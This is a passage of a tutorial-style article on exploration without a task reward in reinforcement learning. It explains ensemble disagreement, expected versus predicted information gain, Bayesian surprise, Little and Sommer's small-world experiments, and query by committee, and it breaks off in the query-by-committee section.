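# Model disagreement as intrinsic motivation: exploring by predicted information gain without a task reward

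## Exploring without a task reward: the setting and the basic terms

A robot arm that learns by trial and error usually has a task, such as stacking blocks, and a numerical reward that measures its progress. Suppose instead that the arm sits at a table of blocks and will get its task later, perhaps stacking or throwing. Until then, it still needs a way to choose what to try. Moving at random would teach it little, because most of what there is to learn comes from contact with the blocks, which random movement seldom produces. Researchers in reinforcement learning have proposed that the arm learn several models that predict the results of its movements, and go wherever their predictions differ. The arm probably has something left to learn where the models disagree, and it can compute the disagreement before it moves. *Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object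 Manipulation* (Sancaktar, Blaes and Martius, 2022) presents such an agent for a simulated arm, inspired by children's free play.

### States, actions and rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act so as to collect reward. The problem is usually formalized as a Markov decision process. The *state* $s$ describes the situation at one time step. For the simulated arm, it consists of ten numbers for the gripper (its position, its opening and the speeds of both) and twelve for each block (its position, its orientation and the speeds of both). An *action* $a$ is what the agent does in one step. For the arm, it consists of four numbers, three that move the gripper through space and one that opens or closes it. The *transition probabilities* $p(s' \mid s, a)$ give the chance of each possible next state $s'$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state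 and action. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state.

At every step the agent receives a reward $r_t$, and it tries to maximise the expected value of the discounted sum

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent prefers the shorter route. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts.

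A *task reward* comes from whoever sets the task, while the agent computes an *intrinsic reward* from its own models or experience. Both are added to the agent's total reward in the same way, so an algorithm that can maximise one can maximise the other. But the reward for stacking a tower stays fixed, whereas a reward for finding something unfamiliar falls as the agent learns, so the agent's objective keeps changing.

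Disagreement is one of many intrinsic rewards. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 of them and sorted them into families. Curiosity rewards, which include disagreement, increase with prediction error, uncertainty or learning progress. Entropy rewards favor visits to rarely seen states, and competency rewards favor the ability to bring about reliably distinguishable outcomes.

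### World models

The agent does not know the transition probabilities, so it has to learn an approximation to them. In the usual sense, set out in *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026), a *world model* predicts the next state, or several states in a row, from the current state and an action. When the agent sees only camera images, the model often predicts a compressed code of the next image, which takes much less computation than predicting every pixel. If the agent feeds each prediction back into the model with another action, it gets an *imagined rollout*, a sequence of predicted states, without having to visit them.

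An agent can use such rollouts to plan each time it chooses an action. A common way to do this is the cross-entropy method. The agent draws many random action sequences, runs each through the model, and adds up the predicted rewards. It keeps the few sequences with the highest totals, draws new ones that resemble them, and repeats. It then carries out only the first action of the best sequence, observes the resulting state, and plans again. Sancaktar and colleagues used a refined version of this planner.

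The alternative is to train a policy on imagined rollouts, so that the agent can then act without search. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) did this in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* with Plan2Explore, an agent that learns from images. As Murphy points out, planning at decision time is much slower, but it works with any reward function. This suits an intrinsic reward that keeps changing, because a trained policy has to adapt each time the reward changes.

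Rollouts are only as accurate as the model, which is unreliable where the agent has no data. An agent that learns a model once and then relies on it can therefore plan its way into a region where the predictions are wrong. The usual remedy is to alternate between collecting data and improving the model. Without a task reward, the intrinsic reward alone determines which data to collect.

### Ensembles

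An *ensemble* is a group of models, called *members*, that learn the same prediction problem separately. Members trained on the same data can still differ because a neural network typically has more adjustable numbers, its weights, than the data can determine. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them until the predictions fit the data. Two networks with different starting weights will both come to fit the pushes that the arm has already made, but their predictions can differ for a push that it has never made.

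The members also differ because they see the training batches in different orders. Resampling the data adds another difference. In the bootstrap, each member learns from its own $N$ random draws, with replacement, from the $N$ recorded transitions. The chance that a member's sample leaves out a given transition is $(1 - 1/N)^N$, about 0.37 for large $N$, so each member learns from roughly 63% of the distinct transitions.

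Resampling is optional. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) reports that random starting weights and shuffled data were enough for good results in practice, with every network learning from the full data set. The exploring agents mostly do the same. The five members of Sekar and colleagues' ensemble differ in starting weights and data order, and Sancaktar and colleagues gave each member its own random batches.

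Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, used the variance of the ensemble members' predictions for a given state and action as an intrinsic reward. The reward is small where the agent has plenty of data, because all members learn roughly the same thing, and larger where it has little data, because their predictions differ more.

### Uncertainty that data can remove and uncertainty that it cannot

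An agent's uncertainty about an outcome is *epistemic* if it comes from lack of data, and *aleatoric* if the outcome itself is random. If the arm has never pushed the red block, the agent has no data on the block's weight, so its uncertainty about where a push will send the block is epistemic. A few pushes remove it. Suppose another block contains a lamp that flashes green or blue at random whenever the gripper touches it. Uncertainty about the next colour is aleatoric, and even a thousand touches would not improve the agent's predictions. An agent that explores in order to learn should therefore push the red block rather than touch the one with the lamp.

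Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that the line between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the model and the context. If the arm could inspect the lamp's circuit, the colours might become predictable, and the same uncertainty would count as epistemic.

A second complication, which matters more for exploration, is that whether uncertainty can be removed depends on which data the learner can get. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, describes a learner whose data all come from one place, where every observation is a fair coin flip. At a second place, which the learner never visits, the outcome equals a hidden bit. Data from the first place carry no information about that bit, however much the learner collects, but a single observation at the second place would reveal it. Most machine learning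 takes its data as given, but an exploring agent chooses where to collect data, so it can go to the second place if its intrinsic reward is higher for going there.

### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

To compare actions by what they teach, the agent needs a unit of uncertainty. The *entropy* of a random outcome $X$ with probabilities $p(x)$ is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x),$$

measured in bits. It is the average surprise at the outcome, where less probable outcomes surprise more. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has none.

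The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* measures how far a set of predicted probabilities $q$ is from the true probabilities $p$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log_2 \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The KL divergence is the average surprise of someone who predicts with $q$, minus the average surprise that would remain if they knew $p$ exactly. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten and a model treats it as fair, the model's average surprise is 1 bit, of which 0.47 bits are unavoidable, so the divergence is 0.53 bits. The divergence is zero when the model's probabilities are correct, however random the coin is. Swapping the two distributions changes the result. For a fair coin and a model that expects 90% heads, the divergence is 0.74 bits.

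*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X; Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y),$$

where $H(X \mid Y)$ is the entropy of $X$ that remains, on average, once $Y$ is known. The measure is symmetric, so $X$ carries as much information about $Y$ as $Y$ does about $X$. Let $X$ be the next flip of a coin and $Y$ the kind of coin it is. The agent may know the kind already, or it may have drawn the coin blindly from a bag that holds two kinds in equal numbers.

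| What the agent knows about the coin | Entropy of the next flip | Entropy left once the kind is known | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is fair | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| It is either two-headed or two-tailed | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| It lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

The next flip is equally unpredictable in every row, so an agent that considered only unpredictability could not distinguish these coins. Yet it would learn nothing from flipping the fair coin, while one flip of the second coin would remove all its uncertainty about that coin. The 0.53 bits in the last row match the divergence computed above because mutual information is the average divergence between the probabilities of $X$ with $Y$ known and the probabilities without it.

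The same subtraction works for the arm. Put the next state $s'$ in place of the flip, and the unknown parameters $\theta$ of the world model in place of the kind of coin. Given the data so far,

$$I(s'; \theta \mid s, a) = H(s' \mid s, a) - H(s' \mid \theta, s, a).$$

The first term on the right is the total uncertainty about the outcome of action $a$. The second is the aleatoric part, which would remain even if the agent knew the true parameters. Their difference is the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty. It is also the action's *expected information gain*, which is how much the agent can expect to learn about $\theta$ by trying the action.

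### Free play first, tasks later

Experiments on this kind of exploration run in two phases. In *free play*, the agent receives no task reward. It trains its world model and ensemble on the data it has, acts to maximise the intrinsic reward, adds the new transitions to its data, and repeats. In the second phase, the agent faces *downstream tasks*, usually given as reward functions it has not seen before. This setup is practical because collecting data often takes the most resources, and one round of free play can serve many tasks. Keller and colleagues go further and propose that the purpose of intrinsic motivation is to build a world model that lets an agent take up new tasks with little or no practice.

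A *zero-shot* solution uses no further interaction with the environment, but it may involve more training. Sancaktar and colleagues' arm plans with the new reward function in the model it already has, without further training. Sekar and colleagues use the new reward function to score the stored data, then train a new policy inside the world model, which requires no new experience.

*Few-shot* adaptation allows a relatively small amount of new interaction. In one experiment, Keller and colleagues gave an agent 5 million steps of free play in Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting, followed by 500,000 steps of practice on the task. They kept the world model and the stored data but replaced the policy with an untrained one, so that any advantage over learning from scratch had to come from the model and data acquired during free play. Other researchers start from the policy learned during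 free play, which makes results hard to compare across papers.

### Three open questions

The case for disagreement as a reward depends on the answers to three questions.

Disagreement is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, but the spread of an ensemble also depends on how its members learn. Young proved that under some forms of training the spread shrinks to zero while the epistemic uncertainty does not change.

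Disagreement is a variance, and expected information gain is a difference of entropies. An argument that connects them has to make assumptions about the noise in the environment and about how well a few networks can represent everything the agent considers possible.

Exploring this way may not help with later tasks. An agent could learn a great deal about its world but very little that stacking requires. Young also has a formal version of this worry, in which an observation can carry as much information as possible about the hidden facts and still be useless for the one prediction that someone needs.

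## What an action is expected to teach: information gain and predicted information gain

In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed a measure of how much information an experiment provides. He had in mind experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision, and an agent in free play runs experiments of this kind all the time. The measure starts from a *prior*, the probabilities $p(\theta)$ that the experimenter gives to the possible values of an unknown parameter $\theta$. Once the experiment yields an outcome $y$, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a *posterior*, $p(\theta \mid y)$. The information from that outcome is the drop in entropy from prior to posterior. Nobody knows the outcome in advance, so the value of the experiment is the average drop over all possible outcomes:

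$$I(\theta; Y) = H(\theta) - \sum_y p(y)\, H(\theta \mid Y = y).$$

If the experiment is an action $a$ and the outcome is the next state $s'$, this quantity is the action's expected information gain, $I(s'; \theta \mid s, a)$. Lindley's formula subtracts entropies of the parameters rather than of the outcome, but mutual information is symmetric, so the result is the same. Entropies of the outcome are usually easier to work with, since the simulated arm's next state has a few dozen numbers and its world model has many thousands of weights.

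Lindley's measure doesn't specify what the experimenter wants to learn about. In *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, MacKay (1992) considered three possibilities for a learner that chooses its next data point: the model's parameters, its predictions at inputs that matter, or which of several models is right. Each leads to a different criterion, so two learners that both "maximise information" may choose different data. All three criteria assume that the truth is among the hypotheses the learner considers, which MacKay thought might be their main weakness.

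### Missing information

*Learning and exploration in action-perception loops* (Little and Sommer, 2013) applied this approach to an agent that moves around a small world. The world has a finite number of states and actions, and the agent always sees which state it is in, so a table of transition probabilities describes the world completely. Let $\theta_{sa}(s')$ be the true probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$, and let $\hat\theta_{sa}(s')$ be the agent's estimate. The agent's goal is to make its estimates match the true probabilities.

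To score the match, they took a measure that E. Pfaffelhuber had defined in 1972. The *missing information* is the sum of the KL divergences between the true and the estimated probabilities over all states and actions:

$$I_M = \sum_{s,a} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\theta_{sa} \,\|\, \hat\theta_{sa}).$$

Every pair of state and action has the same weight, including pairs that the agent will hardly ever meet again.

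Their first theorem concerns what the agent should believe after it has seen some data. Assume that the true table came from a known prior. Then the estimate with the lowest expected missing information is the average of $\theta_{sa}$ over the posterior. The proof is short. For any candidate estimate $\phi$, the expected divergence is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{s'} \theta_{sa}(s') \log_2 \theta_{sa}(s')\Big] - \sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}[\theta_{sa}(s')] \log_2 \phi(s').$$

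Only the second term depends on $\phi$. With its minus sign, it is the average surprise of someone who predicts with $\phi$ when outcomes follow the probabilities $\mathbb{E}[\theta_{sa}]$, which is lowest when $\phi$ equals those probabilities.

If a coin's bias is equally likely beforehand to be anything between 0 and 1, the posterior average for the chance of heads after $h$ heads and $t$ tails is $(h+1)/(h+t+2)$. An agent that has seen one flip, a head, should therefore expect heads with probability 2/3. If it used the raw frequency instead, its estimate would be 1, and its missing information would be infinite if the coin could land tails.

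### From realised gain to predicted gain

The first theorem solves the learning problem but does not help the agent choose an action. For that it would need to know how much each action will reduce the missing information. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, observes outcome $x$, and updates its estimate from $\hat\theta_{sa}$ to $\hat\theta_{sa}^{x}$. The realised gain is

$$I_G(s,a,x) = \sum_{s'} \theta_{sa}(s') \log_2 \frac{\hat\theta_{sa}^{x}(s')}{\hat\theta_{sa}(s')}.$$

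The agent cannot compute this, since it does not know the true probabilities and will not know $x$ until it has acted.

The realised gain can also be negative. If the coin of unknown bias from the earlier example is in fact fair, the agent's first estimate of 1/2 is exactly right by luck. A single flip moves the estimate to 2/3 or 1/3, which makes the predictions worse by 0.085 bits. If the coin were two-headed, a single flip would improve them by 0.415 bits.

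What the agent can compute is the average gain over everything it considers possible. It imagines one outcome $x$ of the action and works out the estimate $\hat\theta_{sa}^{x}$ that it would then hold. By the definition of the estimate, $\hat\theta_{sa}^{x}$ is also the average of the true probabilities over all the tables that would still be plausible after $x$. So the agent can put $\hat\theta_{sa}^{x}$ in place of the unknown $\theta_{sa}$ in the formula for the gain, and the result is the KL divergence of the updated estimate from the current one. It repeats this for every outcome and averages the results, using its current estimate of how probable each outcome is:

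$$\mathrm{PIG}(s,a) = \sum_x \hat\theta_{sa}(x)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat\theta_{sa}^{x} \,\|\, \hat\theta_{sa}\big).$$

This is the *predicted information gain*, which equals the expected value of $I_G$ given the data so far (Little and Sommer's second theorem). The agent can compute it before acting, using only its prior and its past observations.

The updated estimate must come first in the divergence. *Learning in embodied action-perception loops through exploration* (Little and Sommer, 2011), a preprint of the same work, prints the two estimates in reverse order, although its derivation leads to the order above.

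Psychologists had already used the same formula to model how people choose evidence when testing a hypothesis, as a plausible measure of how far a belief is likely to move. The theorem adds a reason to prefer this measure, because the belief's expected movement equals its expected progress toward the truth. Other measures of distance lack this property, such as the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For the coin of unknown bias, one flip moves the agent's prediction by an L1 distance of 0.33, but the expected distance between prediction and truth falls only from 0.50 to 0.40, so an agent that rewarded itself for L1 movement would overestimate how much it learns.

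### What the theorems assume

Both theorems need an accurate prior. They average over the worlds that the agent considers possible, weighted by how probable it considers each one, so a wrong prior makes the prediction wrong. In an extreme case, an agent is certain that a coin is fair when it actually has two heads. No run of heads will change the agent's estimate, and its predicted information gain is zero for every flip, although it is missing a full bit of information. MacKay had pointed out this weakness. It affects any intrinsic reward of this type, because an agent that wrongly believes it has nothing to learn somewhere has no reason to go there.

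Little and Sommer avoided the problem in their main experiments by giving each agent the exact distribution from which they had drawn its world. The 2011 preprint also reports a milder test of a wrong prior, in which agents explored while estimating the number in the prior that controls how random the transitions tend to be. Those agents soon learned as fast as agents given the correct number from the start. They still knew the general form of the prior, so the test does not cover an agent with seriously mistaken assumptions.

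The second theorem also assumes that the agent's beliefs about different transitions are independent, so that trying one action in one state tells the agent nothing about any other. This can hold for a table of separate probabilities, but not for a neural network, which uses the same weights for all its predictions. One push of a heavy block may change the arm's predictions for many other pushes. Suppose a single hidden bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, fixes the outcomes of a hundred different actions. One observation reveals the bit, so the missing information falls by one bit for each action, or 100 bits in total. The formula for PIG gives 1 bit, because it counts only the action the agent tries.

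### How predicted information gain differs from expected information gain

Expected information gain and predicted information gain (PIG) are both averages over possible outcomes that the agent can compute before it acts. Expected information gain measures how much an outcome will reveal about the parameters, while PIG measures how much the outcome will improve the agent's prediction for the next time it tries the same action.

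PIG is the mutual information between the action's coming outcome $x$ and the outcome after that, because it averages the divergence between predictions of the later outcome made with and without knowing $x$. The two outcomes are independent given the parameters, so $x$ provides information about the later outcome only through the parameters. PIG therefore cannot exceed the expected information gain.

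The coin of unknown bias gives concrete numbers. Before any flips, the predicted chance of heads is 1/2, and an imagined head would raise it to 2/3. The divergence is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\log_2\tfrac{4}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\log_2\tfrac{2}{3} \approx 0.277 - 0.195 = 0.082 \text{ bits}.$$

An imagined tail gives the same value by symmetry, so PIG is 0.082 bits. The expected information gain is the entropy of the next flip minus the average entropy of a flip whose bias is known. The first is 1 bit. The second, averaged over all biases from 0 to 1, is $1/(2\ln 2)$, or about 0.721 bits. The expected information gain is therefore 0.279 bits, more than three times PIG.

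Now suppose the agent has seen five heads and five tails. It again predicts heads with probability 1/2, but another head would raise that probability only to 7/13, or 0.538, so PIG has fallen to 0.004 bits. The remaining plausible biases lie near 1/2, so the average entropy of a flip with known bias is now 0.942 bits, and the expected information gain is 0.058 bits.

| What the agent believes about the coin | PIG | Expected information gain |
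|---|---|---|
| Any bias is equally probable, no flips yet | 0.082 bits | 0.279 bits |
| The same, after five heads and five tails | 0.004 bits | 0.058 bits |
| It lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time | 0.320 bits | 0.531 bits |
| It is either two-headed or two-tailed | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| It is fair, for certain | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Both measures are zero for a coin the agent correctly knows to be fair, and they also agree when one flip removes all the agent's uncertainty. Between these extremes they can differ greatly, and the difference relative to their size grows with experience. For a coin of unknown bias, the expected information gain shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$ as the number of flips $n$ grows, while PIG shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n^2$.

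The two are still closely related. Since mutual information is an average divergence, an action's expected information gain equals the missing information that the agent should expect to have about that action. PIG is the part of this missing information that one more try should remove. The first flip of the unknown coin removes 0.082 of the 0.279 bits on average, leaving 0.197, and the PIG values over endless flips add up to the full 0.279 bits. If an action has a high expected information gain but a low PIG, the agent can still learn from it, but slowly.

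For this reason the two measures can rank actions differently. For example, an agent might choose between the coin it has flipped ten times and a new coin that it believes is two-headed with 99.5% probability and two-tailed otherwise. An agent that maximises expected information gain prefers the old coin, which offers 0.058 bits against 0.045 for the new one. An agent that maximises PIG prefers the new coin, because one flip would show which kind it is and so deliver all 0.045 bits, against 0.004 for the old one. Expected information gain suits the goal of learning the parameters, and PIG suits the goal of predicting better after the next step, so the choice between them depends on MacKay's question of what the learner wants information about.

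### Rewards that come after the outcome

Several well-known intrinsic rewards use the same kind of divergence but compute it only after the agent has observed the outcome. Such a *retrospective* reward can reinforce an action that turned out to be informative, but it cannot by itself identify an informative action that the agent has never tried.

The earliest example is from Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995), in *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*. Their agent models its environment by counting how often each action in each state has led to each next state. After each step, its reward is the size of the change that the new observation made to the model. They measured this change as the sum of absolute differences between probabilities, the difference in entropy, or a KL divergence. The agent learns by Q-learning, which estimates the long-run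 value of each action in each state from the rewards received, without using a model to look ahead. Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018), in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, class this reward as "knowledge seeking" in their comparison of intrinsic motivations.

Storck and colleagues tested the entropy-based reward in a chain of ten states with ten actions. In the first nine states, nine of the actions did nothing and the tenth moved the agent one state along. In the last state, every action led to a state picked at random, so almost everything worth learning was there. Random exploration did far better at first. After 1,024 steps, the summed divergence between the learned and the true probabilities was 3.0 for random exploration and about 68 for the rewarded agent. The rewarded agent overtook random exploration between 8,000 and 16,000 steps, and by 262,144 steps its divergence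 was 0.35, compared with 1.07 for random exploration. In a larger version with 100 states and 100 actions, random exploration needed about 1.6 billion steps to get close to the true total entropy, and the rewarded agent needed 26 million. The slow start fits a retrospective reward, because the agent had to reach the last state by chance several times before Q-learning could pass its value back along the chain.

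Another retrospective measure is *Bayesian surprise*, which Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi developed to predict where people look in a video. It is the KL divergence of the posterior over the parameters from the prior, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(\theta \mid y) \,\|\, p(\theta))$. Averaged over outcomes, it equals Lindley's expected drop in entropy, but for a single outcome the two can have opposite signs. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that a coin lands heads nine times in ten, and gives the remaining 10% to the possibility that it lands tails nine times in ten. If it then sees a tail, both kinds of coin become equally probable, so its entropy rises from 0.47 to 1 bit and Lindley's measure for this outcome is −0.53 bits. Bayesian surprise is +0.74 bits, because the agent's beliefs have changed a lot. For a head, the entropy drops by 0.37 bits and the surprise is 0.10 bits. Weighted by the chances of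 a head (0.82) and a tail (0.18), both measures average 0.21 bits. An agent that plans with the average can therefore use either measure, but the choice matters for an agent that waits for the outcome, because the entropy version would penalise it for discovering that its confident belief was doubtful.

Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, brought Bayesian surprise to neural world models. VIME stands for Variational Information Maximizing Exploration. At each step the agent receives the task reward, if there is any, plus a bonus:

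$$r'_t = r_t + \eta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\theta \mid \text{data}, s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \,\|\, p(\theta \mid \text{data})\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the urge to explore. The exact posterior over the weights of a neural network is out of reach, so they approximated it. Each weight of the network has its own bell-shaped distribution, with a mean and a spread, instead of a single value. Training adjusts these means and spreads, and a simple formula gives the divergence between two such sets of distributions. Retraining the network after each transition would cost too much. Instead, the agent estimates how far one transition would shift the distributions from a single step of optimisation, and it retrains periodically on stored data. It also divides each bonus by a typical value of recent ones, so that only relative differences count.

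"VIME: Variational Information Maximizing Exploration" tests its method on simulated control tasks where the agent gets no reward until it succeeds, such as driving an underpowered car out of a valley or swinging a pole upright. An agent that explored by adding random noise to its movements almost never reached the goal. With VIME, the same learning algorithm performed significantly better. These tasks have a reward, however rare, so they test whether information gain helps an agent find it, not how well the agent learned its environment.

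The bonus in VIME depends on $s_{t+1}$, so the agent receives it only after reaching that state. Houthooft and colleagues justified it as a sample of the expected information gain, since averaging the divergence over next states gives the mutual information. Their formula averages over next states from the true environment, while mutual information is defined using the agent's own predictions, so the two averages agree only to the extent that those predictions are right. A retrospective reward has a small advantage here because it is computed from real outcomes.

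Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, note that VIME was introduced without a proof that its bonus fades. They prove that bonuses based on information gain converge to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain about how its environment works. The last row of the coin table shows the end point of this process.

### Learning small worlds

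To test whether PIG is a good guide in practice, Little and Sommer built 200 worlds of each of three kinds (Dense Worlds, Mazes and 1-2-3 Worlds) and measured how fast the missing information fell.

A Dense World has 10 states and 4 actions. Any action can lead from any state to any other, with transition probabilities drawn uniformly from all possible distributions, so the world has no particular layout. A Maze has 36 rooms in a six-by-six grid. Its four actions usually move the agent up, down, left or right, with some randomness, and walking into a wall leaves the agent where it is. Thirty transporters hidden in the walls carry it to a single room. The agent knows which transitions are possible, but not which direction each action favours. A 1-2-3 World has 10 states and three actions. The first action always leads to the same next state, the second leads to one of two with equal chance,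 and the third to one of three. One state is a target more often than the rest, so the agent tends to end up there.

The 1-2-3 Worlds matter because their prior is discrete. After a single try of the first action, the agent knows its effect exactly. In the other two kinds, estimates only sharpen gradually. (The 2011 preprint used 1-2-3 Worlds with 20 states, so its figures for that kind are not directly comparable.)

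To check the second theorem, they compared the average PIG with the average realised gain over successive observations. The two matched in all three kinds of world. Since every agent had the correct prior, a mismatch would have pointed to an error in the theorem or the code.

Two reference agents marked the range of possible results. One chose its actions at random. The other was "unembodied": before every action it could jump to any state, and it always took the state and action with the highest PIG in the world. No agent that has to move from state to state should be expected to learn faster. In Dense Worlds the random agent did about as well as the unembodied one, so a better exploration strategy could add little. In Mazes and 1-2-3 Worlds the unembodied agent did clearly better.

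The simplest strategy for an embodied agent is to greedily take the action with the highest PIG in its current state. It follows the same rule as the unembodied agent but cannot jump to an arbitrary state. The *embodiment index* measures the effect of this restriction as the relative difference between the areas under the two agents' learning curves.

| Kind of world | States | Embodiment index | Greedy PIG compared with random actions | Benefit of planning several steps ahead |
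|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense Worlds | 10 | 0.02 | No better | Little left to gain |
| Mazes | 36 | 2.59 | No better | Largest |
| 1-2-3 Worlds | 10 | 1.27 | Better | Moderate |

In Mazes, choosing actions greedily by PIG does no better than chance. The agent knows the PIG of each action in its current room, but the most informative rooms may be many steps away. To reach them, it has to pass through familiar rooms where every action has a similarly low PIG. The transporters make this worse by repeatedly returning it to the same room. Even an intrinsic reward that is exactly right for each action can therefore be useless to an agent that looks only one step ahead.

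To look further, Little and Sommer used *value iteration*, a standard method that works backwards from the future. The agent first sets the value $Q_0(s,a)$ of every state and action to its PIG. It then repeats the update

$$Q_{k+1}(s,a) = \mathrm{PIG}(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat\theta_{sa}(s') \max_{a'} Q_k(s',a')$$

ten times, with $\gamma = 0.95$, and takes the action with the highest value. After the first update, an action is also worth something if it leads to a state where the agent can learn, after the second if it leads to a neighbour of such a state, and so on. In Mazes this cut the missing information much faster than either greedy choice or random action.

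The method is approximate in two ways. It treats the PIG of each action as fixed, although every visit lowers it, so a plan may count the same information gain several times. It also predicts where actions lead using the model that the agent is still learning. To measure the effect of this second approximation, they gave one agent the true transition probabilities for planning only. That agent did better only in Mazes, and its advantage was small compared with the gain from planning itself. The advantage was larger in worlds where the average path between two states was longer. Surprisingly, ten steps of lookahead were enough even in Mazes where the average path was longer than ten steps. They attribute this to noise in the transitions, which gives the agent some chance of reaching a distant state sooner, and even a small chance is enough to guide the planner.

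They also looked for features of a world that make planning useful. In some worlds, random actions lead to the same few states most of the time. The more unevenly random actions visited a world's states, the higher its embodiment index. It also matters how long an action's effects last. An action affects where the agent will be many steps later in Mazes, and a few steps later in 1-2-3 Worlds. In Dense Worlds the effect soon fades, so there is little to plan.

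### Comparison with other ways of exploring

The planning agent was then compared with strategies from the reinforcement learning literature. Always taking the action tried least often in the current state was no better than random action in any of the worlds. Heading for the least-visited states beat random action in Mazes but fell far short of planning with PIG, and it did worse than random action in the other two kinds of world. Counting visits gives an action with one certain result as much weight as an action with three possible results, although the agent needs only one try to learn the first and several to learn the second.

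Storck and colleagues had proposed combining their reward with Q-learning, but this combination generally did worse than random action. It started slowly and caught up later, as it had in their own experiments. Little and Sommer showed that the KL version of this reward, computed with the posterior average as the model, is also an expected gain in the sense of their second theorem. It is the amount of information the agent should estimate, in hindsight, that it gained from its last observation. Predicted information gain (PIG) is the average of that quantity over the possible next outcomes.

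The poor result could therefore come from the retrospective reward or from Q-learning. The 2011 preprint separated these causes by swapping the algorithms paired with the two rewards. PIG with Q-learning did about as badly as the original combination, so Q-learning caused most of the problem. The retrospective reward with value iteration did as well as PIG in Mazes but not in 1-2-3 Worlds, because the two environments have different priors. When estimates improve gradually, as in Mazes, an agent that learned something from an action last time will probably learn a little more from it next time. In a 1-2-3 World, the agent learns everything about the first action by trying it once, so a large past gain is a sign that there is nothing left to learn.

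This weakens the simple case against retrospective rewards. When the agent plans with a model, past gain can predict future gain well enough to be useful, as long as learning proceeds smoothly. These tests provide little evidence about worlds too large for the agent to try every action at least once, where it has no past gain to use for most actions.

Little and Sommer also compared PIG with two measures from psychology. One predicts how much the probability of the most likely outcome will change, and the other predicts how far the estimates will move in L1 distance. With the same planner, PIG beat the first in all three kinds of world and the second in 1-2-3 Worlds. Missing information is a KL divergence, so using it as the score may have favoured PIG, which is also built from KL divergences. When Little and Sommer repeated the comparison with L1 distance as the score, PIG still beat the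 L1 measure in 1-2-3 Worlds.

### Using the learned models for tasks

A stronger answer to that objection is to score the agents on something other than model accuracy. Little and Sommer interrupted exploration at several points and gave each agent two types of task. In navigation, it had to plan the quickest route between every pair of states. In reward collection, it was told the reward at each state, drawn at random from a normal distribution, and had to plan how to collect as much as possible in 100 steps. They used ten sets of rewards for each world. The agent planned with its current model, which would now be called a zero-shot test. They then calculated how well each plan would do in the actual world and compared it with the best possible plan.

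Excluding the reference agents, the agent that explored by planning with PIG was the only one in the top group for both navigation and reward collection in all three kinds of world. The comparison also included BOSS, a reinforcement learning algorithm that explores in order to earn reward. BOSS practised by choosing random target states and learning to reach them, which is close to the navigation test. Even so, it performed worse on both tasks with the model it learned than the PIG agent did with its own.

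This is early evidence that exploring for information prepares an agent for tasks it has not seen, but the test conditions were unusually favorable. The tasks used every state as a start and a target, so they covered the whole world evenly, just as missing information weights every transition equally. An agent that faced tasks in only one corner of a Maze might do better to study that corner. The main comparison also gives only the strategies' ranks, not how many steps or how much reward separated first from third.

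The worlds were also small enough for the agent to keep a table of every transition and to use the correct prior. The computation needed for value iteration grows with the number of states, and the computation needed for PIG can grow with the square of that number. The simulated arm's positions and speeds vary continuously, so an agent controlling it cannot list every state, let alone calculate how each outcome of each action would change its beliefs. Such agents use the spread of an ensemble's predictions to approximate PIG with less computation.

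## Why disagreement between models stands in for information gain

### Query by committee

Researchers used disagreement to measure information long before they used it to explore. In 1992, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, in *Query by Committee*, considered a learner that puts questions to a teacher and wants to ask as few as possible. The teacher applies a hidden rule that gives every input the answer yes or no, and never makes a mistake. The rules that fit all the answers so far make up the *version space*, and the learner considers each of them equally probable. If a fraction $p$ of the version space predicts yes for some input, the teacher's answer provides

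$$-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. The maximum is 1 bit, at $p = 1/2$, where either answer eliminates half of the remaining rules.

The learner usually cannot compute $p$, because the version space has a complicated shape. Instead, it draws an even number of rules at random from the version space. It then asks about an input for which half of this *committee* predicts yes and the other half no. The larger the committee, the closer each question comes to splitting the version space in half.

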